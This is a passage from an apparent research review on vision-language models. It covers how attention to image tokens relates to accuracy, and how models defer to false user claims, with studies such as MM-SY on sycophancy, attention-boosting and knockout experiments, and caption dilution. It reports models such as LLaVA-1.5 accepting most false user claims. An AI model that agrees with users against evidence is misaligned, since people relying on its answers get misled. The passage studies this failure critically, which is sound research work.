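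Sinha and colleagues conclude that attending to the correct option is necessary but not sufficient for solving a puzzle. To show that it isn't sufficient, they report 35.7% accuracy in the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option. This figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. The model solved 43.5% of all the puzzles, and a positive correlation between attention and accuracy should put the top quarter above that average. The table is better evidence for their point, because on wrong answers the correct option got almost as much attention as the one the model chose.

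### Focused attention with no link to correctness

Both of these studies required knowing where the evidence was. Someone using a model usually doesn't know this, and may trust an answer because the attention map looks focused. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether focused attention is a good reason to trust an answer, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured how widely attention spreads over the image with the entropy $H=-\sum_{j\in I}\hat a_j\ln\hat a_j$, which Jung and Wang's sharpness measure also uses. Entropy can be converted to a number of tokens with $e^{H}$, so an entropy of 4.5 corresponds to attention spread equally over 90 tokens, with none elsewhere. They also counted the separate regions that receive the most attention.

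Over 3,090 questions, neither entropy nor the number of regions had a detectable link with correctness. The correlations were −0.012 and 0.001, and the confidence intervals exclude anything stronger than about 0.05 in either direction. Pooling the questions could hide opposite links for different kinds of question, but in a separate comparison on 1,000 questions about whether an object is present, the AUROC was also 0.50, no better than chance, in each of the three models. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result, but it isn't a replication because it uses the same 3,090 questions and involves several of the same researchers.

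This doesn't contradict the results from the puzzles. Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, but not where. A map focused on the wrong object, or dominated by a visual sink, scores as well as one focused on the right object. A classifier trained on the full attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, which do include location, had an AUROC of 0.725.

Attention maps were still less informative than other signals. A classifier trained on a token's vector in a single layer had an AUROC of 0.956 in LLaVA-1.5, 0.971 in Qwen2-VL and 0.738 in PaliGemma. Asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81.

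Mann and colleagues also found that hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. They conclude that models need attention to extract visual features, even though its sharpness doesn't indicate whether the answer will be right. Hiding a random 30% would have been a useful control, because losing any large part of an image could lower accuracy.

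In one example, an image shows three baseball players and LLaVA-1.5's attention forms three distinct regions, but the model answers "four" with a probability of 92%. In another, PaliGemma says a dog has no collar, though the collar is clearly visible. The researchers describe the model's attention as sharply focused on the dog, with an entropy of 0.321. If that figure is on the same scale as the others, it corresponds to attention spread equally over about 1.4 tokens, too few to cover the dog in most images. The model's attention may have been mainly on a sink token.

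### How an attention alarm fails

An alarm that warns the user whenever attention is scattered can go off when the answer is right, and it can miss a wrong answer given while attention is focused.

Mann and colleagues found that in about 15% of 100 wrong answers from LLaVA-1.5, attention was focused only on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to a chair but answered that there was no chair. In about 22% of right answers, attention was scattered, with an entropy above 4.5. Most of these answers were to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy, which a model can answer from the general look of the image.

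The 15% covers only wrong answers with near-perfect attention, so it isn't the share of errors that an entropy-based alarm would miss. An alarm that missed only 15% of errors and wrongly flagged 22% of right answers would be a good one, which isn't possible if entropy is no better than chance. Many other wrong answers must therefore fall between near-perfect and scattered attention.

Suppose a model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and a detector flags an answer when entropy exceeds 4.5. It flags 22% of the right answers, or 154. If entropy is unrelated to correctness, it also flags about 22% of the wrong ones, or 66. Only 30% of the flagged answers are then wrong, the same as if the detector had picked answers at random, and it misses 234 of the 300 errors.

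The two rates are also rough. The first is based on about 15 cases that the researchers classified themselves. They say the failures came from a test of whether named objects are present. A question about rain doesn't belong in that test, so the right answers may come from a different mix of questions than the failures.

An alarm based on how much the model attends to the image has similar problems, as Raghu and Pandev's monitor showed on MathVista. An alarm based on where it attends could work better, but would require knowing in advance which part of the image contains the answer.

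### Errors from memory and errors from a false claim

A model can ignore what an image shows even when the prompt contains no false claim. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered familiar images, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a chicken. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has. Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the original images correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy in counting, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version.

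Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, so the models could count some of the altered features once fewer cues pointed to the familiar answer. Writing the subject's name on the altered image lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, perhaps because accuracy was already low. The five models are closed, so these scores don't show where attention fell. The results are still a reason for a study of deference to check first that the model answers correctly without the user's claim. Otherwise, an error that comes from memory could look like agreement with the user.

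A model can attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. A user's false claim could therefore mislead the model without drawing any attention away from that part, and normal attention to the image wouldn't show that the model had relied on it.

The finding that focused attention is not linked to correctness is harder to apply to misleading text. On an ordinary question, a wrong answer has to come from a misreading, a failure of reasoning or the model's memory. A false claim in the prompt gives the model a wrong answer to copy and adds tokens that compete for attention. Low image attention could therefore predict errors better on misleading prompts than on ordinary questions. The HallusionBench results give a slight hint of this. Image attention predicted errors best on that test set, and Vo and colleagues note that its questions often lean towards a wrong answer.

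Where a model attends in the image could also matter more or less when there is a false claim. To find out, researchers would have to mark the evidence in each image, keep only the questions that the model answers correctly without the claim, and compare its attention to the evidence when it accepts the claim and when it resists. Lyu and colleagues came close to this test by using outlined objects, but the false sentences were in the model's own reasoning.

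## Experiments that change the attention weights

Researchers test whether low attention to the image causes wrong answers by changing the attention weights and checking whether the answers change. The results can be ambiguous, because an edit that gives the image more weight also takes weight from the text, usually including the user's claim. If the model's answer then no longer agrees with the claim, the cause may be the added weight on the image or just the reduced weight on the claim.

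### Where the hypothesis came from

The idea that sycophancy comes from too little attention to the image in later layers goes back to MM-SY, a benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024 and published with further tests in 2025. The benchmark has 1,500 simple questions about photographs, 150 for each of ten skills such as counting, naming colours and recognising sports.

Each test is a two-round conversation. The model picks one of four options, and the user then urges it to switch to another, in a tone that ranges from a mild suggestion to a demand. As before, the sycophancy rate covers cases where the model answers correctly and the user then makes a false claim, and the correction rate covers cases where the model answers incorrectly and the user gives the right answer.

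The researchers trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5 to resist false claims. They fine-tuned one on its usual training data plus 1,000 conversations in which the model keeps its right answers and accepts true corrections. They trained the other on 10,000 examples using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one. Fine-tuning lowered the sycophancy rate from 94.6% to 25.4% and the correction rate from 98.6% to 42.1%. Preference training lowered the sycophancy rate to 5.4% and the correction rate to 1.7%.

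Li and colleagues then compared the three versions on 800 conversations with a false claim, measuring the ratio of attention per image token to attention per text token. The ratios were similar in the first 15 layers. In later layers, both trained versions had a higher ratio than the original, and the preference-trained version had the highest. The total share of attention on the image showed a similar trend. The researchers based their hypothesis on this difference between the versions.

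The same figures would appear if the cause ran the other way. A model that has learned to disregard the user will probably put less weight on the user's words, and some of the difference will go to the image tokens. The preference-trained version supports this reading. It gave the image the most attention in the later layers, yet it kept its answer whether or not the user was right, rejecting more than 98% of the true corrections.

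### Raising the image scores

To test the hypothesis directly, Li and colleagues raised the attention scores of image tokens before the softmax, without any training. If $e_i$ is the score of image token $i$, the new score is

$$e'_i=e_i+\lambda\,|e_i| ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the boost. Text scores stay the same. Because the formula adds the absolute value, it never lowers a score. Doubling the scores, as Lyu and colleagues did in their failed attempt to steer reasoning models, lowers the negative ones.

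The table shows the effect of the boost in different layers.

| Model and boosted layers | First-round accuracy | False claims accepted | True corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 84.7% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 16–32 | 88.3% | 64.4% | 67.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 1–16 | 26.8% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| InstructBLIP, none | 78.0% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| InstructBLIP, layers 16–32 | 69.7% | 59.6% | 62.0% |
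| BLIP-2, none | 71.9% | 38.3% | 25.6% |
| BLIP-2, layers 16–32 | 71.5% | 34.3% | 24.5% |

Boosting attention in layers 1 to 16 lowered LLaVA-1.5's first-round accuracy almost to the 25% expected from random guessing, so the lower sycophancy rate in that condition does not indicate better judgement. Boosting attention in layers 16 to 32 left the model working and made it agree with far fewer false claims. Attention in the later layers therefore affects LLaVA-1.5's sycophancy.

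However, the boost reduced LLaVA-1.5's acceptance of true corrections by 31.6 percentage points and of false claims by 30.2. The model had accepted true corrections 4.0 points more often than false claims, and the boost narrowed that gap to 2.6 points. In InstructBLIP, the gap went from 2.6 to 2.4 points. The boost made both models less likely to accept the user's claims, true or false, but no better at telling them apart. Fine-tuning, by comparison, widened LLaVA-1.5's gap to 16.7 points.

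The correction rate covers only questions the model first got wrong. If the model had misread the image, relying more on the image would also make it reject the true correction. The lower correction rate is therefore consistent with the model using the image more, but it doesn't support the idea that the added attention helped the model see what it had missed.

The 2025 version added a test in which the model answers incorrectly and the user says so without naming an alternative. Boosting layers 16 to 32 raised the share of errors that the model corrected from 3.0% to 10.3% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 2.7% to 15.2% in InstructBLIP, but lowered it from 11.2% to 2.8% in BLIP-2. The two gains suggest that the boost did more than make the models less likely to change their answers. They could also come from guessing. A model that switches at random among the three remaining options will be right a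 third of the time, so LLaVA-1.5 would reach 10.3% by switching in 31% of cases. To rule this out, the researchers would have to give the same message after correct answers and count how many the model changes.

### Where the extra attention goes

The boost raises some image tokens more than others. With $\lambda=0.9$, the value used for LLaVA-1.5, a score of 3 becomes 5.7, which multiplies the token's exponentiated score by about 15, while a score of 6 becomes 11.4, which multiplies it by more than 200. Image tokens with high scores can therefore gain the most, and in LLaVA-1.5 these include visual sinks. If much of the new weight went to sinks, the boost would have worked mainly by reducing the text's contribution.

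The formula has an even odder effect on negative scores. With $\lambda=0.9$, scores of −3 and −1 become −0.3 and −0.1, so two image tokens whose weights differed by a factor of 7.4 end up with nearly equal weights. With $\lambda=1.1$, the setting used for InstructBLIP, the same scores become 0.3 and 0.1, so the less relevant token gets more weight than the more relevant one. This may help explain why InstructBLIP's first-round accuracy fell by 8.3 points. Li and colleagues didn't publish how the boost changed attention to sinks, other image tokens or the user's words, so we can't tell which of these changes mattered.

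### How a boost can fix an error it doesn't explain

Suppose that an edit multiplies every image token's exponentiated score by $g$. If the image starts with share $S$ and the false claim with share $C$, the new shares are

$$S'=\frac{gS}{1-S+gS},\qquad C'=\frac{C}{1-S+gS}.$$

The second formula shows that the claim loses weight even though the edit never touches its scores.

Suppose that, for the photograph of three soccer players, the image tokens receive 0.30 of the attention and have values of +1, which favor the answer "three". The false claim's tokens receive 0.20, all of it taken from a text sink, and have values of −2, which favor "two". All other tokens have values of 0.

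| | Image share | Claim share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the claim | 0.30 | – | +0.30 ("three") |
| With the claim | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 ("two") |
| With the claim, image boosted ($g=2$) | 0.46 | 0.15 | +0.15 ("three") |

Increasing attention to the image can correct an error even when the misleading claim that caused it drew no attention away from the image. A successful correction therefore shows that the balance between image and claim affects the answer, but not that the claim had changed the model's attention to the image.

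Boosting image attention also changes errors that are unrelated to false claims. Lee and Hwang tested PAI, the method that inspired Li and colleagues' formula, on LLaVA-1.5-7B without misleading text. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.9% to 35.5%. But accuracy on a test of whether named objects are present fell from 87.1% to 85.8%, and the share of answers with invented content on a separate set of difficult questions rose from 71.3% to 72.3%. Because a boost can reduce some errors and increase others even without misleading text, a drop in errors after a boost is weak evidence about how false claims affect the model.

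Chen and colleagues removed most of the sycophancy in text-only models, which have no image to attend to, by disabling a few attention heads that carried the user's opinion. An edit that weakens a false claim in a vision-language model may also work by limiting the claim's influence on the answer, whether or not attention to the image tokens changes.

### Captions that take attention from the image

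The clearest evidence that added text can worsen answers while attention to the image falls comes from captions that are often accurate. In *GEASS*, Li and Zhang (2026) asked four small open models to describe an image in detail, then gave each model its own description along with the image and a question. Each of the 425 photographs had two questions. One was about the whole scene, such as whether a giraffe is feeding from a tree. The other was about a small, off-centre object covering less than 5% of the picture, such as a second giraffe lying in a corner.

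The caption raised the models' average accuracy on questions about the whole scene from 65.4% to 70.1% and lowered it on questions about details from 70.8% to 63.2%. In two of the models, the researchers measured attention from the token that produces the answer. The last column of the table was calculated with the dilution rule from earlier, $S(1-w)$, where $w$ is the share of attention on the caption.

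| Model | Image share without caption | Image share with caption | Caption's share | Image share expected from dilution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 62.4% | 47.1% | 22.3% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.0% | 43.5% | 26.1% | 42.9% |

The caption seems to have reduced the attention weight on the image by about the same proportion as the weight on everything else. This dilution accounts for nearly all of the fall that Li and Zhang describe as the caption pulling attention off the image, although the dilution rule is only approximate for weights averaged over many heads.

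How much the added text reduced accuracy depended on its content. The researchers tested four kinds of text, each 56 tokens long, on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that they had trained to reason before answering.

| Added text | Accuracy on the whole scene | Accuracy on details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| Neutral filler | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| The caption with its words shuffled | 63.0% | 66.0% |
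| Another image's caption | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| The image's own caption | 67.4% | 58.4% |

Filler, shuffled words and an unrelated caption lowered accuracy on details by 1.6 to 2.7 points, while the image's own caption lowered it by 9.6. Li and Zhang didn't publish how much attention went to the image with the other texts. If filler reduced attention to the image about as much as the caption did, that reduction could explain only a small part of the caption's effect on accuracy. It could explain more if filler drew little attention away from the image.

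The effect of a caption also depended on whether it mentioned what the question was about. Captions that mentioned it raised accuracy by 5.4 to 7.4 points across the four models, for both kinds of question. Captions that left it out lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 6.9 points on questions about the whole scene and by 10.0 to 14.5 points on questions about details. Because the captions omitted most of the small objects, they lowered accuracy on detail questions overall.

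This differs from deference because an incomplete caption makes no false claim. But when a detailed caption doesn't mention an object, a model might take that as evidence that the object is absent. That would explain why incomplete captions hurt answers to questions like the one about the second giraffe, without needing attention as a cause. When the caption did cover the question, answers improved, even though the caption still competed with the image for attention.

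### Taking weight back from the caption

Li and Zhang also found that, on detail questions, the fraction of image attention on the object in question dropped by 14.6 points in InternVL2-8B and 16.9 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On questions about the whole scene, it dropped by 3.8 and 4.5 points. Dilution doesn't explain these drops, because within a single head it would have left the fraction unchanged.

To test whether the attention shift causes the errors, Li and Zhang divided the weights on caption tokens by a number $\gamma$ when the model produced its answer, then rescaled all weights to sum to 1. Accuracy on details rose steadily as $\gamma$ grew. At the best setting it was 72.5%, compared with 63.2% with the unedited caption and 70.8% with no caption. Accuracy on the whole scene stayed at about 70%. They conclude that the attention shift causes the errors on details.

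The experiment shows that the caption's attention weight affects the answer. Because the edit changes two quantities at once, it doesn't show that attention to the image had been too low. Suppose the attention shares are 0.44 on the image, 0.26 on the caption and 0.30 on other tokens, close to the figures for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table compares the edit, with $\gamma=4$, with two edits that would each change only one of the quantities.

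| Edit | Image | Caption | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Divide caption weights by 4 and rescale | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Move weight from the caption to a text sink | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Move weight from a text sink to the image | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

If moving attention weight from the caption to a sink restored the correct answers, the caption's influence would be enough to explain the harm. Extra attention to the image would be enough to overcome the caption if moving weight from a sink to the image restored them. GasEraser makes an edit similar to the second one and recovered part of the accuracy lost to false statements, but it did not test true corrections.

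Li and Zhang's edit also can't directly reverse the shift away from the object. It multiplies the attention weights on all image tokens in a head by the same factor, so the object's fraction of that head's image attention stays the same. That fraction could recover only indirectly, if an edit in one layer changed the queries in later ones. It is therefore doubtful that the edit worked by returning attention to the object.

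Answers can improve just as well without any change to attention. The method that gives *GEASS* its name runs the model with and without the caption and combines the two sets of word scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=z_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{caption}}-z_{\text{clean}}).$$

The weight $\alpha$ is small when the model is already confident without the caption, when the caption does little to reduce its uncertainty, or when the caption would overturn a confident answer. Weighting the caption by $\alpha$ gave 71.2% on questions about details and 69.9% on questions about the whole scene, close to the results of the attention edit. Improving results on these questions therefore requires only reducing the caption's influence when it is unhelpful.

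### Training on words that need the image

Training can raise attention to the image without an edit to each answer. To select their training data, Lee and Hwang used a measure based on perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step:

$$\text{visual information gain}=\ln\frac{\text{perplexity with the blurred image}}{\text{perplexity with the real image}}.$$

For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", the gain was 0.92 with the matching photograph, meaning the photograph cut perplexity by a factor of 2.5. With a photograph of a dog, the gain was −0.52. The gain can also be calculated for single words. In the training data, "black" had a gain of 6.08 and "of" had a gain of 0.01.

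The researchers kept the 70% of image examples with the highest gain and trained only on the words in them that passed the same threshold. The resulting version of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the image a larger share of attention than the original did throughout the network, and the difference was largest in the middle layers.

They then adapted the test by Deng and colleagues that pairs a photograph with a false description. After the new training, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 42.3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 36.8% to 42.9% in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and from 30.5% to 39.3% in ShareGPT4V-7B. Without the false description, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored about the same before and after the training (77.9% and 78.2%), so its better resistance to misleading text doesn't come from a general gain in accuracy.

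However, the higher attention may be a by-product of the training. The researchers measured attention only on ordinary photographs, without the false descriptions, so it is unclear whether the models resisted those descriptions because they kept attending to the image. They also didn't report how the retrained models use accurate descriptions. A model that had learned to ignore all added text would do equally well on a test where all the added text is false. Even after training, a false description still lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by about 36 points.

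### Blocking attention to the image

Attention knockout blocks attention to chosen tokens. Researchers add minus infinity to those tokens' scores before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the tokens get no weight, and the remaining weights increase so that they still sum to 1. Osaka and colleagues measure the effect as knockout loss, which is accuracy without the knockout minus accuracy with it.

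A model may normally use a link it doesn't need, so blocking that link may not lower accuracy. Accuracy can also stay the same because the block corrected as many answers as it made wrong. Osaka and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from unchanged accuracy that the model doesn't use the image.

The result also depends on which tokens are blocked from attending to the image. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) distinguishes between blocking only the token about to produce the next word and blocking every token after the image. Only the second also prevents image information from reaching that token indirectly through earlier text tokens.

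Osaka and colleagues show how much the visual information stored in text tokens can matter. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B which quarter of a simple drawn scene contained a certain object, and then how many objects of a given colour were in that quarter. The model had to reason before answering the second question. To keep the text constant, they had it continue from the same 64 tokens of reasoning, with and without letting the second question's tokens attend to the image. They then blocked attention to the image for the rest of the response. This lowered the score by 6 points when the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image and by 14 when they had not. When the 64 tokens came from reasoning the model had originally written without that access, the drops were 16 and 36 points.

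A false claim that comes after the question can't change the information already stored in the question's tokens. In MM-SY, for instance, the claim follows the image, the first question and the model's first answer. Visual information stored in the question and answer tokens is still available when the user objects, and it may reduce the effect of any loss of direct attention to the image.

A knockout could also lower accuracy by disrupting the model in some general way. To address this, Osaka and colleagues replaced the image tokens' keys and values with those from a scene in which they had recoloured the relevant objects to change the correct count. Making the swap before the model had written down the colours it needed moved its answers towards the altered scene's count, but making it afterwards did not. Recolouring an object elsewhere in the scene caused no clear loss of accuracy. The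 earlier swap therefore changed the answers because the model was using the image's content at that point, not merely because the swap disrupted it.

Osaka and colleagues didn't test false claims, but the same swap with a false claim in the prompt would show whether the model's answer still depends on the image. If the answer agrees with the claim and stays the same when the relevant part of the image changes, the claim has replaced the image as the source of the answer. If the answer still changes with the image, it depends on both.

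### Blocking and boosting one word at a time

Gupta and colleagues studied four models from the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families on responses that draw on different sources in turn. In one task, the model names a fruit in a picture and then solves an unrelated arithmetic problem. In another, a caption contradicts the image about where one object is or which way it faces. The prompt tells the model to report the discrepancy, so this task doesn't test whether the model defers to the false caption.

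In the fruit task, attention to the image peaked when the models wrote the fruit's name and fell when they wrote the answer to the arithmetic problem. Blocking attention to the image at these peaks made the responses much worse. Some models relied on what usually follows in text, and some said that the image showed nothing relevant. Smaller models sometimes carried over information from the other source, while stronger models could recover later in the response.

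The researchers also tried the opposite, multiplying the attention weights on the relevant source by a factor $\beta$ at the moment the model needed it and then rescaling. If the source already has a share $\alpha$ of the attention, the real increase is

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha+\beta\alpha}.$$

With $\beta=3$, a source's share grows by a factor of 2.5 if it starts at 0.10, but by a factor of only 1.4 if it starts at 0.60. Gupta and colleagues report that well-timed boosts significantly improved performance.

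These results are good evidence that attention to the image matters when a model writes a word that depends on the image. They don't show that false text reduces that attention. The prompt included a warning that the caption and image disagreed, so the models had no basis for treating the caption as true, but a user's false claim comes without such a warning.

### Lowering attention without a false claim

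For short answers, lowering attention as much as a false claim does, but without the claim, often doesn't lead to similar errors. It should lead to some of them if lost attention caused deference. The complete blocks described earlier, by Salazar and colleagues and by Osaka and colleagues, reduced accuracy little or not at all. In REVEAL, a false claim removed only part of the attention to the video. The models and tasks differ, but if a complete loss does so little, a partial loss seems unlikely to produce a wrong answer by itself.

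Losing attention to the image may do more harm when the prompt contains a false claim, because the claim gives the model a specific wrong answer to adopt. To test this, researchers could lower attention to the image by equal amounts in prompts that contain a false claim, a true claim or neutral filler. They would have to send the removed weight to a text sink. An ordinary knockout would spread it over all the remaining tokens, so if the image had held a share of 0.30, the false claim's weight would rise by 43%. The model might then accept the claim more often because the experiment had increased attention to it.
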